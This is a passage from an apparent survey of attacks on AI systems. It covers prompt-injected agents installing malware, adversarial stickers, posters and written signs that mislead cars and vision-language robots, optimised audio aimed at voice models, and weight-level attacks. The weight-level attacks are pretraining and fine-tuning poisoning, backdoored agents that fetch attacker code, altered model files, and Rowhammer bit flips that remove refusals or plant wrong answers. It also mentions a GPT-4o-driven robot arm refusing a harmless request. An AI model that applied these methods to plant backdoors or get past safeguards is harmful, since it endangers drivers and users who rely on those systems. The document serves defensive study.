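An agent that can run programs can also install one for an attacker, so a malicious input may compromise a previously uncompromised device within a minute. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents, describes demonstrations in which hidden instructions made computer-use and coding agents run code that installed ordinary remote-control malware. According to the survey, the attack needed the language model only to gain access, and the malware then kept control without it. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that researchers at Tenet Security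 also found ways to trick coding agents into running code of an attacker's choice.

The user may not notice the attack. In one AgentHijack case, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker and then went back to its assigned software installation. Taking down the malicious web page would protect later visitors, but it would not remove malware from a machine or make a stolen key secret again.

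## Do attacks work through cameras, microphones and road signs?

Some attacks work through cameras, microphones and road signs, but much less reliably than attacks on files. Printed posters have made real cars display road signs that weren't there, and noise from a laptop speaker has made an audio model produce a chosen command. But in the broadest test on real cars, published attacks for hiding road signs nearly always failed. One ordinary television advert set off thousands of devices, but researchers have demonstrated optimised physical inputs on only a handful.

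### What happens between the printer and the model

An attacker who uploads a picture controls every pixel the model receives, but a printed picture changes before it reaches the model. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, daylight changes, and the camera adds noise and sees the print from an unknown distance and angle. From far away, a sign covers so few pixels that its fine detail disappears. The device may then resize or compress the picture. Sound played to a microphone likewise gets weaker with distance, mixes with background noise and echoes off walls.

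Researchers measure this loss with the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that stop fooling a model after a given transformation. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that adversarial images optimised to withstand random noise, a method meant to improve transfer between models, also survived other transformations much better than ordinary adversarial images. Some of the same patterns therefore seem to survive both a change of model and a change of conditions.

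The standard remedy works like the random transformations that help attacks transfer between models: the attacker simulates many physical conditions and optimises the average result. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation:

maximise over x′:  E_r[ log P(t | r(x′)) − λ · d( r(x′), r(x) ) ]

As before, x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and t the attacker's chosen label. Each r is one simulated set of conditions, such as an angle, distance and brightness, so r(x′) is what the model would receive. P is the probability the model gives to t. The function d measures how different the altered and original pictures look under the same conditions, and λ (lambda) sets how much that difference counts against the attack. E_r is the average over random conditions, which the attacker estimates from a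 small batch at each step.

Because of the logarithm, the search favours patterns that work consistently across views. Suppose one pattern gives the wanted label a probability of 99% in half the views and 1% in the rest, while another gives it 40% in every view. The first has the higher average probability, but its average logarithm is −2.3 against −0.9 for the second, so the search selects the second.

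Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It labelled a baseball made the same way an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. The researchers had access to the classifier's weights, so these results show how the attack holds up under physical conditions, not whether it transfers to other models. They also found that an attack generally has to be more visible to work across a wider range of conditions.

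### Stickers and posters on road signs

Road signs became the favourite target because anyone can reach them. A hiding attack puts stickers on a real sign so that a car's camera system misses the sign. An appearing attack uses a poster to make the system detect a sign that isn't there. RP2, a sticker attack from 2018, and its successors SIB (2019) and FTE (2022) all worked outdoors on research models. Their papers reported some transfer to other models.

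Tests on actual cars were rare and small. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. FTE's developers also tested a single car, whose model they did not name.

### Four car models on a rooftop

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, giving five pairings of car and sign. None of the original code for the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks was public, so the researchers rebuilt all three and ran each on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

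They tested each of the resulting 30 combinations three times. They drove towards the sign at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without stickers, the cars displayed the correct sign every time.

| Attack | Transfer rate in its own paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
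|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful attacks worked against the same car's stop sign recognition, in all three runs. That car still recognised every altered speed limit sign. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published transfer rate never worked, so results on research models did not predict which attack would succeed on a car.

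Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Researchers usually average success over individual video frames, but a car with such memory needs to detect the sign only once.

Suppose an approaching car has n separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack fools it each time with probability p. If the chances are independent, then

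hiding attack succeeds = pⁿ,  appearing attack succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 50% and there are five chances, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory in outdoor tests on research models, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attack was built on the model it was meant to fool. SIB's transfer rate was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making one appear.

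But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't retain signs in memory resisted every attack, and the car fooled by two attacks did retain them. Differences between the cars' recognition models and the surrogates probably matter too, but the manufacturers keep their models secret.

The slow approach also gave each car plenty of time to detect the sign, which may have made the sign harder to hide than at normal speed. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate looks too broad because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

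### Posters that make a sign appear

Appearing attacks have since worked as well on real cars as we would expect from the memory argument. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, which uses an image generator to design posters that look like street art. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign.

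The researchers printed the posters at 60 by 60 centimetres and drove two commercial cars past them, ten times for each scenario. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed a sign that did not exist, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing. They moved the car away after each run to clear its memory. They measured what the display showed, not whether the car braked.

Light and distance still mattered in separate outdoor tests. The researchers filmed the posters from up to 30 metres away, using a camera configured like those in Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system. The false speed limit worked in at least 96% of video frames in sun, under cloud and at night. A false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but in 47.8% at night.

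DiffSign's posters also transferred well between detectors. In a simulation with eight detectors, they succeeded 82.7% of the time on average. SIB's poster fooled its own surrogate 98.6% of the time, but no other detector more than about 20%. DiffSign steers the image generator with a written description of the sign instead of adjusting individual pixels, which may keep it from relying on one model's quirks.

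The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that attackers can use black-and-white stripes to make an obstacle seem nearer to a vehicle or farther from it than it is, which could cause a sudden manoeuvre or a collision.

### Written signs for machines that can read

Some experimental robots and vehicles use a vision-language model to decide what to do, so an attacker can give them commands on a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) optimised the wording and appearance of these signs, including their colours. The attacker needed to query the model and know its instructions, but did not need its weights.

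The researchers parked one small robotic vehicle in front of another, so that the right command was to stop, and added a printed sign telling the robot to go ahead. With no sign, GPT-4o wrongly issued a command to proceed in 4% of cases. The rate rose to 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with it off to the side. For InternVL, an open model, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%, respectively. The team took photographs with the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, so the figures appear to measure how often the models gave the wrong command, not how often the robot crashed.

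In one case, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable to the attack because it reads text better.

The wording mattered more than the visual design. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, the full method succeeded 73% of the time. Well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 6% for poorly chosen words with an optimised design. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which could hide its meaning from some passers-by.

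Optimising for varied views helped, as it had with the 3D-printed turtle. A landing sign built for a single camera view succeeded 84% of the time on that view but 48% on new ones. A sign built for several views succeeded 73% of the time on those and 71% on new ones. Burbano and colleagues designed signs separately for each model, so the results show that a sign can work in many scenes but don't show that it transfers between models.

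A robot can't solve the problem by ignoring all writing, because some writing contains warnings it should follow. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a real robotic arm, controlled by GPT-4o, that packed a toy despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. The arm then refused a harmless request because a nearby artwork contained the word "stop", which it should have ignored.

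The same weakness affects assistants in wearable devices, whose cameras capture whatever their owners walk past. In digital tests for *Devil in the Lens* (2026), text in the surroundings was most effective when the assistant had to make a judgement or give guidance. For example, an attack on navigation counted as successful if the assistant sent its user right when the exit was on the left and did not mention the misleading text.

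### An advert that talked to loudspeakers

One loudspeaker can send a command to every voice assistant in a room, and a broadcast can play the same command in millions of rooms at once. Products from one company usually respond to the same wake phrase, so one recording can activate many of them.

In April 2017, a Burger King television advert triggered Google Home speakers without any adversarial optimisation. At the end of the 15-second advert, an actor said Google's wake phrase and asked what the Whopper burger was. Speakers near the television then read aloud from the burger's Wikipedia page (Price, 2017, *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*).

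The smart speakers recognised the words correctly but could not distinguish a voice on television from their owner's. The advert also let anyone who could edit Wikipedia change what the devices said in their answers. According to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*, pranksters changed the page to claim that the burger contained "toenails" and "cyanide".

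The advertising agency's entry for the Cannes Lions (2017) awards said the ad triggered thousands of devices. This rough count comes from a company promoting its own work, and it is a small share of the "millions of Americans" who owned the device, according to *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home* (Roberts, 2017). Google stopped its devices from answering the ad's question within three hours of the broadcast, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Burger King Spams Google Home With New TV Commercial* (2017).

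### Optimised noise across a room

A spoken command is obvious to anyone in the room, so researchers have looked for sounds that only the machine will recognize as a command. Early attacks targeted speech recognition. A 2019 attack used music against a wake-word detector, and a 2020 attack targeted commercial devices. Newer attacks target audio language models, which process sound directly instead of turning it into text first.

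In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues created four seconds of noise to make Qwen2-Audio, an open model, output a command chosen by the attacker. They played the noise on a laptop, recorded it with an iPhone and gave the recording to the model. Noise optimised without simulated distortion always worked when given directly to the model as a file, but never when played through the air. Simulating time shifts and missing frequency bands during optimisation raised the through-the-air success rate to 70%, and also simulating background noise raised it to 100%.

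Those percentages come from running the model ten times on recorded audio, and the paper gives no distance between the laptop and the phone. The researchers had the model's weights. They checked only the text it produced, but a real assistant might also have a separate wake-word detector or ask for a password before sending money. Changing the recorded noise's sampling rate by 20% or compressing it with a neural audio codec stopped the attack.

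Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AudioJailbreak*, concentrated on echoes. A room's effect on sound can be summed up by its impulse response, h, the pattern of echoes that follows a single sharp click. The microphone then receives approximately

recorded sound = played sound ∗ h

where ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the sound. At each step of the search, the researchers averaged the error over several randomly chosen rooms, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over camera angles.

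A smart speaker played the attack just after another loudspeaker had played a question, in a room with an air conditioner, a ticking clock and traffic outside. The attack was meant to make the model answer any question with a rude refusal. The table gives average success rates over eight open models.

| Distance to microphone | Share of all attempts (%) | Range across models (%) | Questions on which it worked at least once in ten tries (%) |
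|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 78 | 66–84 | 99 |
| 2 metres | 60 | 40–68 | 81 |
| 3 metres | 37 | 22–44 | 60 |

These tests used the least stealthy version of the attack, which contained a spoken instruction that a person in the room could hear. The words alone probably don't explain why the attack worked, because the same kind of audio optimised without echoes never worked in the room.

In separate transfer tests, attacks built on open models made OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio give the rude refusal at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of questions. Attempts to make it answer harmful requests always failed.

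Attacks sent as audio files don't have to survive being played aloud and picked up by a microphone. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) disguised their changes to speech, music and other sounds as natural reverberation. They built attacks on open models and sent the ones that worked to commercial voice models from Microsoft and Mistral. When the open model was a version of the commercial one, 52% to 98% of these attacks still worked, depending on their aim. When the two models shared an audio encoder but had different language models, 14% to 65% worked. The researchers did not test phones or smart speakers.

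### How many devices has one physical input affected?

The Burger King advert affected thousands of devices, by far the most of any attack here, and it used ordinary speech. The counts for optimised inputs are tiny. Each successful set of stickers in Wang and colleagues' tests fooled one of four car models, and the DiffSign posters fooled two commercial systems. The written signs misled one small robot, and Sadasivan and colleagues recorded their noise on one phone.

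These counts reflect the size of the experiments more than any known limit. Cars of the same model often run the same software, so a sticker that fooled one of them in every run would probably fool others. If 10,000 cars passed it each day and 2% were vulnerable, it could mislead up to 200 drivers or vehicles a day. But it would affect only traffic on that road, and anyone who noticed it could remove it.

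Optimised noise in a broadcast could reach far more devices at once, but neither over-the-air study of audio models tested a broadcast. The noise would have to still work after passing through the broadcaster's compression, the television's speakers and the acoustics of thousands of different living rooms. An attacker could simulate all of these, but the noise would also have to work on the model in people's smart speakers, and the manufacturer may never have released that model's weights.

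## What can an attacker do by changing the model instead of the input?

An attacker who changes a model's weights can make it respond to a hidden signal, give chosen wrong answers to chosen questions, or stop working altogether. Poisoned training data or an altered model file can affect every device that runs the resulting model, while a bit flip in memory affects a single machine, and only until it reloads the model. Unlike an input attack, each of these methods requires a way to interfere with how the model is built, delivered or run.

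| When the attacker acts | Access needed | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text on web pages that developers later collect | Every device running a model trained on that text |
| Fine-tuning | A way to supply training examples | Every device running a model tuned on them |
| Release or update | Control of the model file before users get it | Every installation of that file |
| After installation | An altered app that the victim installs | Those who install the altered app |
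| While the model runs | A program on the same machine | That machine and anyone it serves, until a reload |

### How a backdoor works

Most of these attacks aim to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If θ′ stands for the altered weights and t for the output the attacker wants, then

f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) for ordinary inputs,  f(x with trigger; θ′) = t

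The three-number classifier from the first section shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose it has a fourth input with a weight of 0, such as a corner pixel that is black (0) in nearly every picture. An attacker changes that weight to −5. Pictures with a black corner get the same scores as before, so the input (1, 1, 0.5, 0) still scores 1.5 and gets a yes. If the corner is white (1), the score drops to −3.5 and the answer is no. A developer who tests the classifier on ordinary pictures will find nothing wrong.

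In a neural network, the attacker usually finds the right weights by adding the trigger to some training examples, labeling those examples t, and training as normal. Someone with access to the finished weights can also edit them directly. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes such an edit, which weakens a language model's safety training only when the trigger is present.

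### Poisoned web pages

Language models learn first from huge collections of web text, and anyone can publish a web page. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure.

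The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

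The experiments did not show that 250 documents could compromise a finished assistant, because they did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning and safety training that follow pretraining. They also did not test whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

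Nor did Souly and colleagues try to get documents into a real developer's data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing so through public comments. They used saved copies of web pages, so they did not post anything on live sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters:

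0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents, which automated posting could manage. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 comments, if they all stayed up and the crawler visited every page. Adverts would not work, because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in ordinary language. A poisoned page that gets through could affect several unrelated developers, because the public archive Common Crawl supplies nearly all the documents in three widely used open training collections.

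### A backdoor that survives training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and whether it survived further training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent fetch and run a program from the attacker's server.

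One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. An employee of that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything. The researchers gave each model 32 tries at every request and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the malicious command. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared.

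The rate depended heavily on the style of the poisoned documents. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger gave a rate of only 3.2% on the largest model. The 92.7% came from ordinary prose, such as a software change note, that stated the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning replaces a model's response habits but does not correct what it has learned as fact. The prose documents are also harder to filter out.

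This attack needed far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500, the punctuation trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. The researchers did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents.

Studies also disagree on whether larger models are easier to poison in a lasting way. Hu and colleagues' attack got stronger as models got larger, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they taught models to favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different fine-tuning data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

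### Fine-tuning data that affects different models

Fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets, which developers choose more carefully, so an attacker needs a way to contribute to one. The attacker might work for a contractor that writes examples, or publish a dataset that developers download.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built datasets that influence models from different companies. They told the model Gemma 3 to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 everyday prompts briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers look innocent, such as one that describes an API as "A software intermediary." Yet models trained on them, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, began to name the United Kingdom when asked for their favourites.

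The table shows the percentage of responses in which three other models named the attacker's subject after training on 20,000 such examples. The rate was zero for all three after training on clean examples.

| Model trained on the data | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 96 | 12 |

The poison carries over between model families. However, an attacker could not predict its strength from one test, because Qwen was the most affected model for one subject and the least affected for the other. Filters did not reliably stop the attack, even when given a full description of it. Having another model paraphrase every answer did not reliably stop it either.

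Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed in clean ones, the effect depended on the percentage that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. By contrast, Souly and colleagues had found in their own fine-tuning tests that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened a backdoor. A plausible reason for the difference is that clean examples seldom contain a backdoor's rare trigger and so do little to contradict it, whereas a general preference competes with everything else in the data.

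Later training can remove a backdoor, but not dependably. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse, about 90 examples, made it comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Later clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of training, with preferences from the same public collection, barely changed Hu and colleagues' backdoor. Those preferences concern harmful answers, so training on them directly counteracts a backdoor that switches off refusals but has little to do with one that writes terminal commands, as Hu and colleagues' does.

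### Altered files and updates

An attacker who controls a finished model file avoids filters and dilution. They can train the backdoor in, check that it works, and publish the result. Every installation then has the same altered weights θ′, so the same trigger works on all of them, though less reliably if it has to pass through a camera or microphone. An official update would reach the most devices, but the attacker would need an insider's access or control of the company's servers. Uploading an attractive model to a public hub is easier, but it affects only the people who download it.

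Model hubs scan uploaded files mainly for malicious code that runs when a model loads. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these scanners cannot detect a behaviour the model has learned, because it is stored in the weights like any other ability. Hugging Face, a popular hub, also lets publishers sign their models, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that few do.

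A backdoor can also spread to products built on the altered model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned agents with backdoors on as many as 5,000 clean examples, and the backdoors persisted. A company that downloads a base model with a backdoor and fine-tunes it on its own trustworthy data may therefore pass the backdoor on to all its customers.

An attacker can alter a model already deployed on phones, but the altered model is hard to spread. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes DeepPayload, which takes apart a compiled model and adds a branch that checks for a trigger, without any retraining. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), researchers extracted models from real apps and rebuilt them in a trainable form, which let them add backdoors without changing the models' structure. The attacker still has to get the altered model onto the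 victim's device, usually inside a repackaged app. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on phone models, calls this impractical and detectable once a system is deployed.

### One file for a whole range of devices

A manufacturer may need a small model for a cheap phone and a larger one for an expensive phone. A supernet is a network that contains many smaller ones, called subnetworks, which share its weights. Each device runs the subnetwork that suits it, or switches between several. A car might use a slow, accurate one when driving carefully through a storm and a faster one in sunshine.

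In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor spreads through such a family. They trained a supernet to recognise traffic signs, then trained it further on data in which 10% of the images had a black square and a false label. Almost every subnetwork they sampled gave the false label to nearly every image with the square, while accuracy on unmarked signs stayed at about 96%. Even when they trained only one subnetwork on the poisoned images, most of the others acquired the backdoor through the shared weights. Devices that run different members of the same family can therefore share a backdoor.

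Such a backdoor is easy to find because a tester can examine any subnetwork. VillainNet hides the backdoor in only one or a few subnetworks. At each training step, the chosen subnetwork learns the false label for marked images, while randomly drawn subnetworks learn the correct one. Training penalizes mistakes more heavily in drawn subnetworks that are less similar to the chosen one. After training, the backdoor worked over 90% of the time in the chosen subnetwork and no more often than chance in nearly all the others.

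If φ (phi) is the share of subnetworks in which the backdoor is detectable, a tester who picks them at random needs on average

number of tests = 1/φ

With ordinary poisoning, φ was 0.994, so one test was usually enough. VillainNet lowered φ to as little as 0.004, which raised the number of tests needed to 250. The average across its variants was 66 tests. Checking every subnetwork is impossible because there can be as many as 10¹⁹ of them.

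This secrecy limits the attack's reach, because the backdoor works only on devices running the chosen subnetwork. The attacker also needs to know how the device selects a subnetwork, and needs either access to the training process or a way to publish a supernet that others adopt. Oygenblik and colleagues used standard image collections and did not test any cars or phones.

### Rowhammer and the exponent bit

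A model's weights sit in the computer's memory while it runs, and an attacker can sometimes change them there. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row slightly disturbs its neighbours. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows so rapidly that a nearby cell loses its charge before the next refresh, and its bit flips. The program has to run on the same machine as the model, but it never opens the victim's data, so the normal barriers between users do not stop it.

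The damage depends on which bit changes. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction m:

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, show what flipping a single bit does to a weight of 0.5, for which E is 14 and m is 0. Changing the last fraction bit gives 0.500488, and changing the sign bit gives −0.5. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so changing it raises E to 30 and the weight to 32,768. That bit is 0 in nearly every weight between −1 and 1, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 65,536, which can make that one weight overwhelm everything else the network computes.

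*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) did this on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. The researchers found eight memory cells they could flip on an NVIDIA A6000, and tried to place a model in memory so that an important bit landed on one of them. A single flip cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 80.26% to 0.02%, which is worse than guessing among its 1,000 labels. Accuracy fell similarly in four other image models. Flips in the fraction bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

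The 0.02% figure is the worst result from 50 attempts, which took about half an hour. Eight attempts were usually enough to ruin a model. The attacker had to share the processor with the victim, which some cloud services allow. Error correction, which repairs single flips, was switched off. Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other NVIDIA processors, an A100 and an RTX 3080, and could not determine why.

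### Flips that steer a language model

An attacker can also break a language model by flipping one well-chosen bit in one of its billions of weights. Guo and colleagues cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 77% to zero by flipping one bit, and got similar results on Llama and Gemma models. They considered only flips that kept the weight within the normal range for its part of the network, so a check for extreme values would miss the change. Finding the right bit required full access to the weights, which anyone has for an open model.

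A model that produces nonsense will soon attract attention. In *TFL*, the same three researchers, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), looked for bit flips with a narrower effect. With fewer than 50 flips, they could make a model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question, such as naming William Henry Harrison as the first US president, with little effect on unrelated questions. They also cite an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, that removed a model's refusals with fewer than 25 flips.

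Another attack makes a model's answers longer, which would raise the bill for customers who pay by the token. Some language models send each token to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* that a small number of experts largely control when an answer ends. By keeping the model from using those experts, in some tests through bit flips, the researchers made answers up to 87 times longer. The content stayed mostly sensible.

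### Why an attack may not suit another machine

The attacker must choose which bit to flip and also find a memory cell that will flip it. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured three memory modules from different manufacturers and found that 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of their memory pages (blocks of 4,096 bytes) contained cells that would flip. Small manufacturing differences determine which cells are weak, so even two chips of the same model have different weak cells.

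Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that about one memory cell in 2,000 is vulnerable. If the patterns of vulnerable cells on two machines are unrelated, a cell that flips on one has about a one-in-2,000 chance of flipping on the other. An attacker therefore has to map a second machine's memory before attacking it, even if it runs the same model.

Hammering also flips cells that the attacker did not choose. OneFlip, an earlier attack, plants a backdoor by changing one ideal bit. When Roy and colleagues ran it on an image classifier with a normal accuracy of 93%, the unplanned flips cut accuracy to 75%, 53% and 67% on the three modules, which a victim would probably notice. ROBBIN starts from a map of the specific module and looks for places in memory where all the flips together produce the backdoor. Its success rate was close to 90% or higher on every module, and accuracy stayed above 83%.

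Part of that success comes from the trigger itself, a patch covering about a tenth of the picture that the researchers had optimised to mislead the classifier. On one module, blocking the vulnerable memory pages reduced the success rate from 95% to 62% for an 8-bit model and from 90% to 49% for a 32-bit one. Roy and colleagues report that the patch alone fools the unaltered models at those lower rates, so an ordinary input attack could achieve more than half of the backdoor's apparent success.

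The bit flips exist only in working memory, so the model file on disk doesn't change. Reloading the model removes both the backdoor and the evidence an investigator would need to find it.

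## Which reaches further, changing inputs or changing parameters?

Parameter changes other than bit flips can reach further than input changes. But the attacker first has to get the change into the model, which is usually harder than putting up a sign or publishing a web page.

| Attack | Access needed | Devices reached | Persistence | Precision | Traces left | Cost | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
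| Input attack | A place where devices will meet the input | Those that meet it and misread it | While the input stays up | High: other inputs work normally | The sign, page or file itself | Low: often a free surrogate and some computing | Easy to remove one input, hard to fix the weakness |
| Poisoned training data | A way into the dataset | All that run the trained model | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Uncertain until training ends | The planted examples, if anyone kept the data | From 250 to 500,000 documents in tests | Hard: find the poison and retrain |
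| Altered model file | Control of an update, or a popular upload | All that install the file | Until someone replaces the file | High: the attacker can test it first | The file, which differs from the original | Little computing, but access is hard to get | Easy if a clean copy exists |
| Bit flip | A program on the same machine | One machine and everyone it serves | Until the model reloads | Varies: can wreck a model or change one answer | None on disk, perhaps error counts | A new memory map for each machine | Reload the model or reset the processor |

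The persistence column understates how long input attacks can last. Taking down a doctored sign removes one copy of the input, but the model is still vulnerable and the attacker can print another sign. By contrast, the owner of an altered model file can remove the backdoor by restoring a clean copy. If the training data was poisoned, there may be no clean copy to restore. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed are a tiny part of a training set, and a developer who can't find them can't remove them and retrain.

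### One machine, many users

A bit flip takes the most preparation per machine. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) attacked image classifiers running on an Intel chip's built-in graphics processor. The attacker's program ran on the main processor, which shares memory with the graphics processor. As in the attack by Roy and colleagues, the backdoor was fitted to the machine's own weak memory cells. The program then paused the victim's software twice, first to move the chosen weights onto weak cells and later to flip the bits before the model started work.

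Across six versions of the classifiers, the trigger produced the attacker's label an average of 88.9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 86.3%. The backdoor then affected all later requests.

A flipped weight on a server can affect every customer whose requests that server handles. Language model servers also often process the opening of a prompt once, store the results in memory, and reuse them for every request that starts the same way. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) found, however, that flipping one bit in these stored results changed answers only for requests with that opening. The damage did not fade over 100 successive requests.

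At 13 of the 16 bit positions, the altered answers almost always stayed coherent. In one answer, "Oxygen" replaced "Helium" in a list of examples, which a user would have no reason to question. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped the bits in software, and nobody had yet used Rowhammer to flip bits in such a stored block.

Bit flips on graphics processors have become much easier to cause. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models, compared with about 16 for *GPUHammer* (Lin and colleagues, 2025). Some of the new flips were so close together that error correction could not repair them. With correction switched on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the processor unusable until someone reset it.

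Such an attack leaves traces because the processor counts the errors it corrects and permanently retires a memory row after an uncorrectable one. A processor with nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank qualifies for return as defective, so repair can mean replacing hardware. The processor keeps these records only when error correction is on, and *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers left it off by default. Error correction can slow these processors by up to 10% and takes about 6% of their memory.

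### Recovering knowledge that a developer removed

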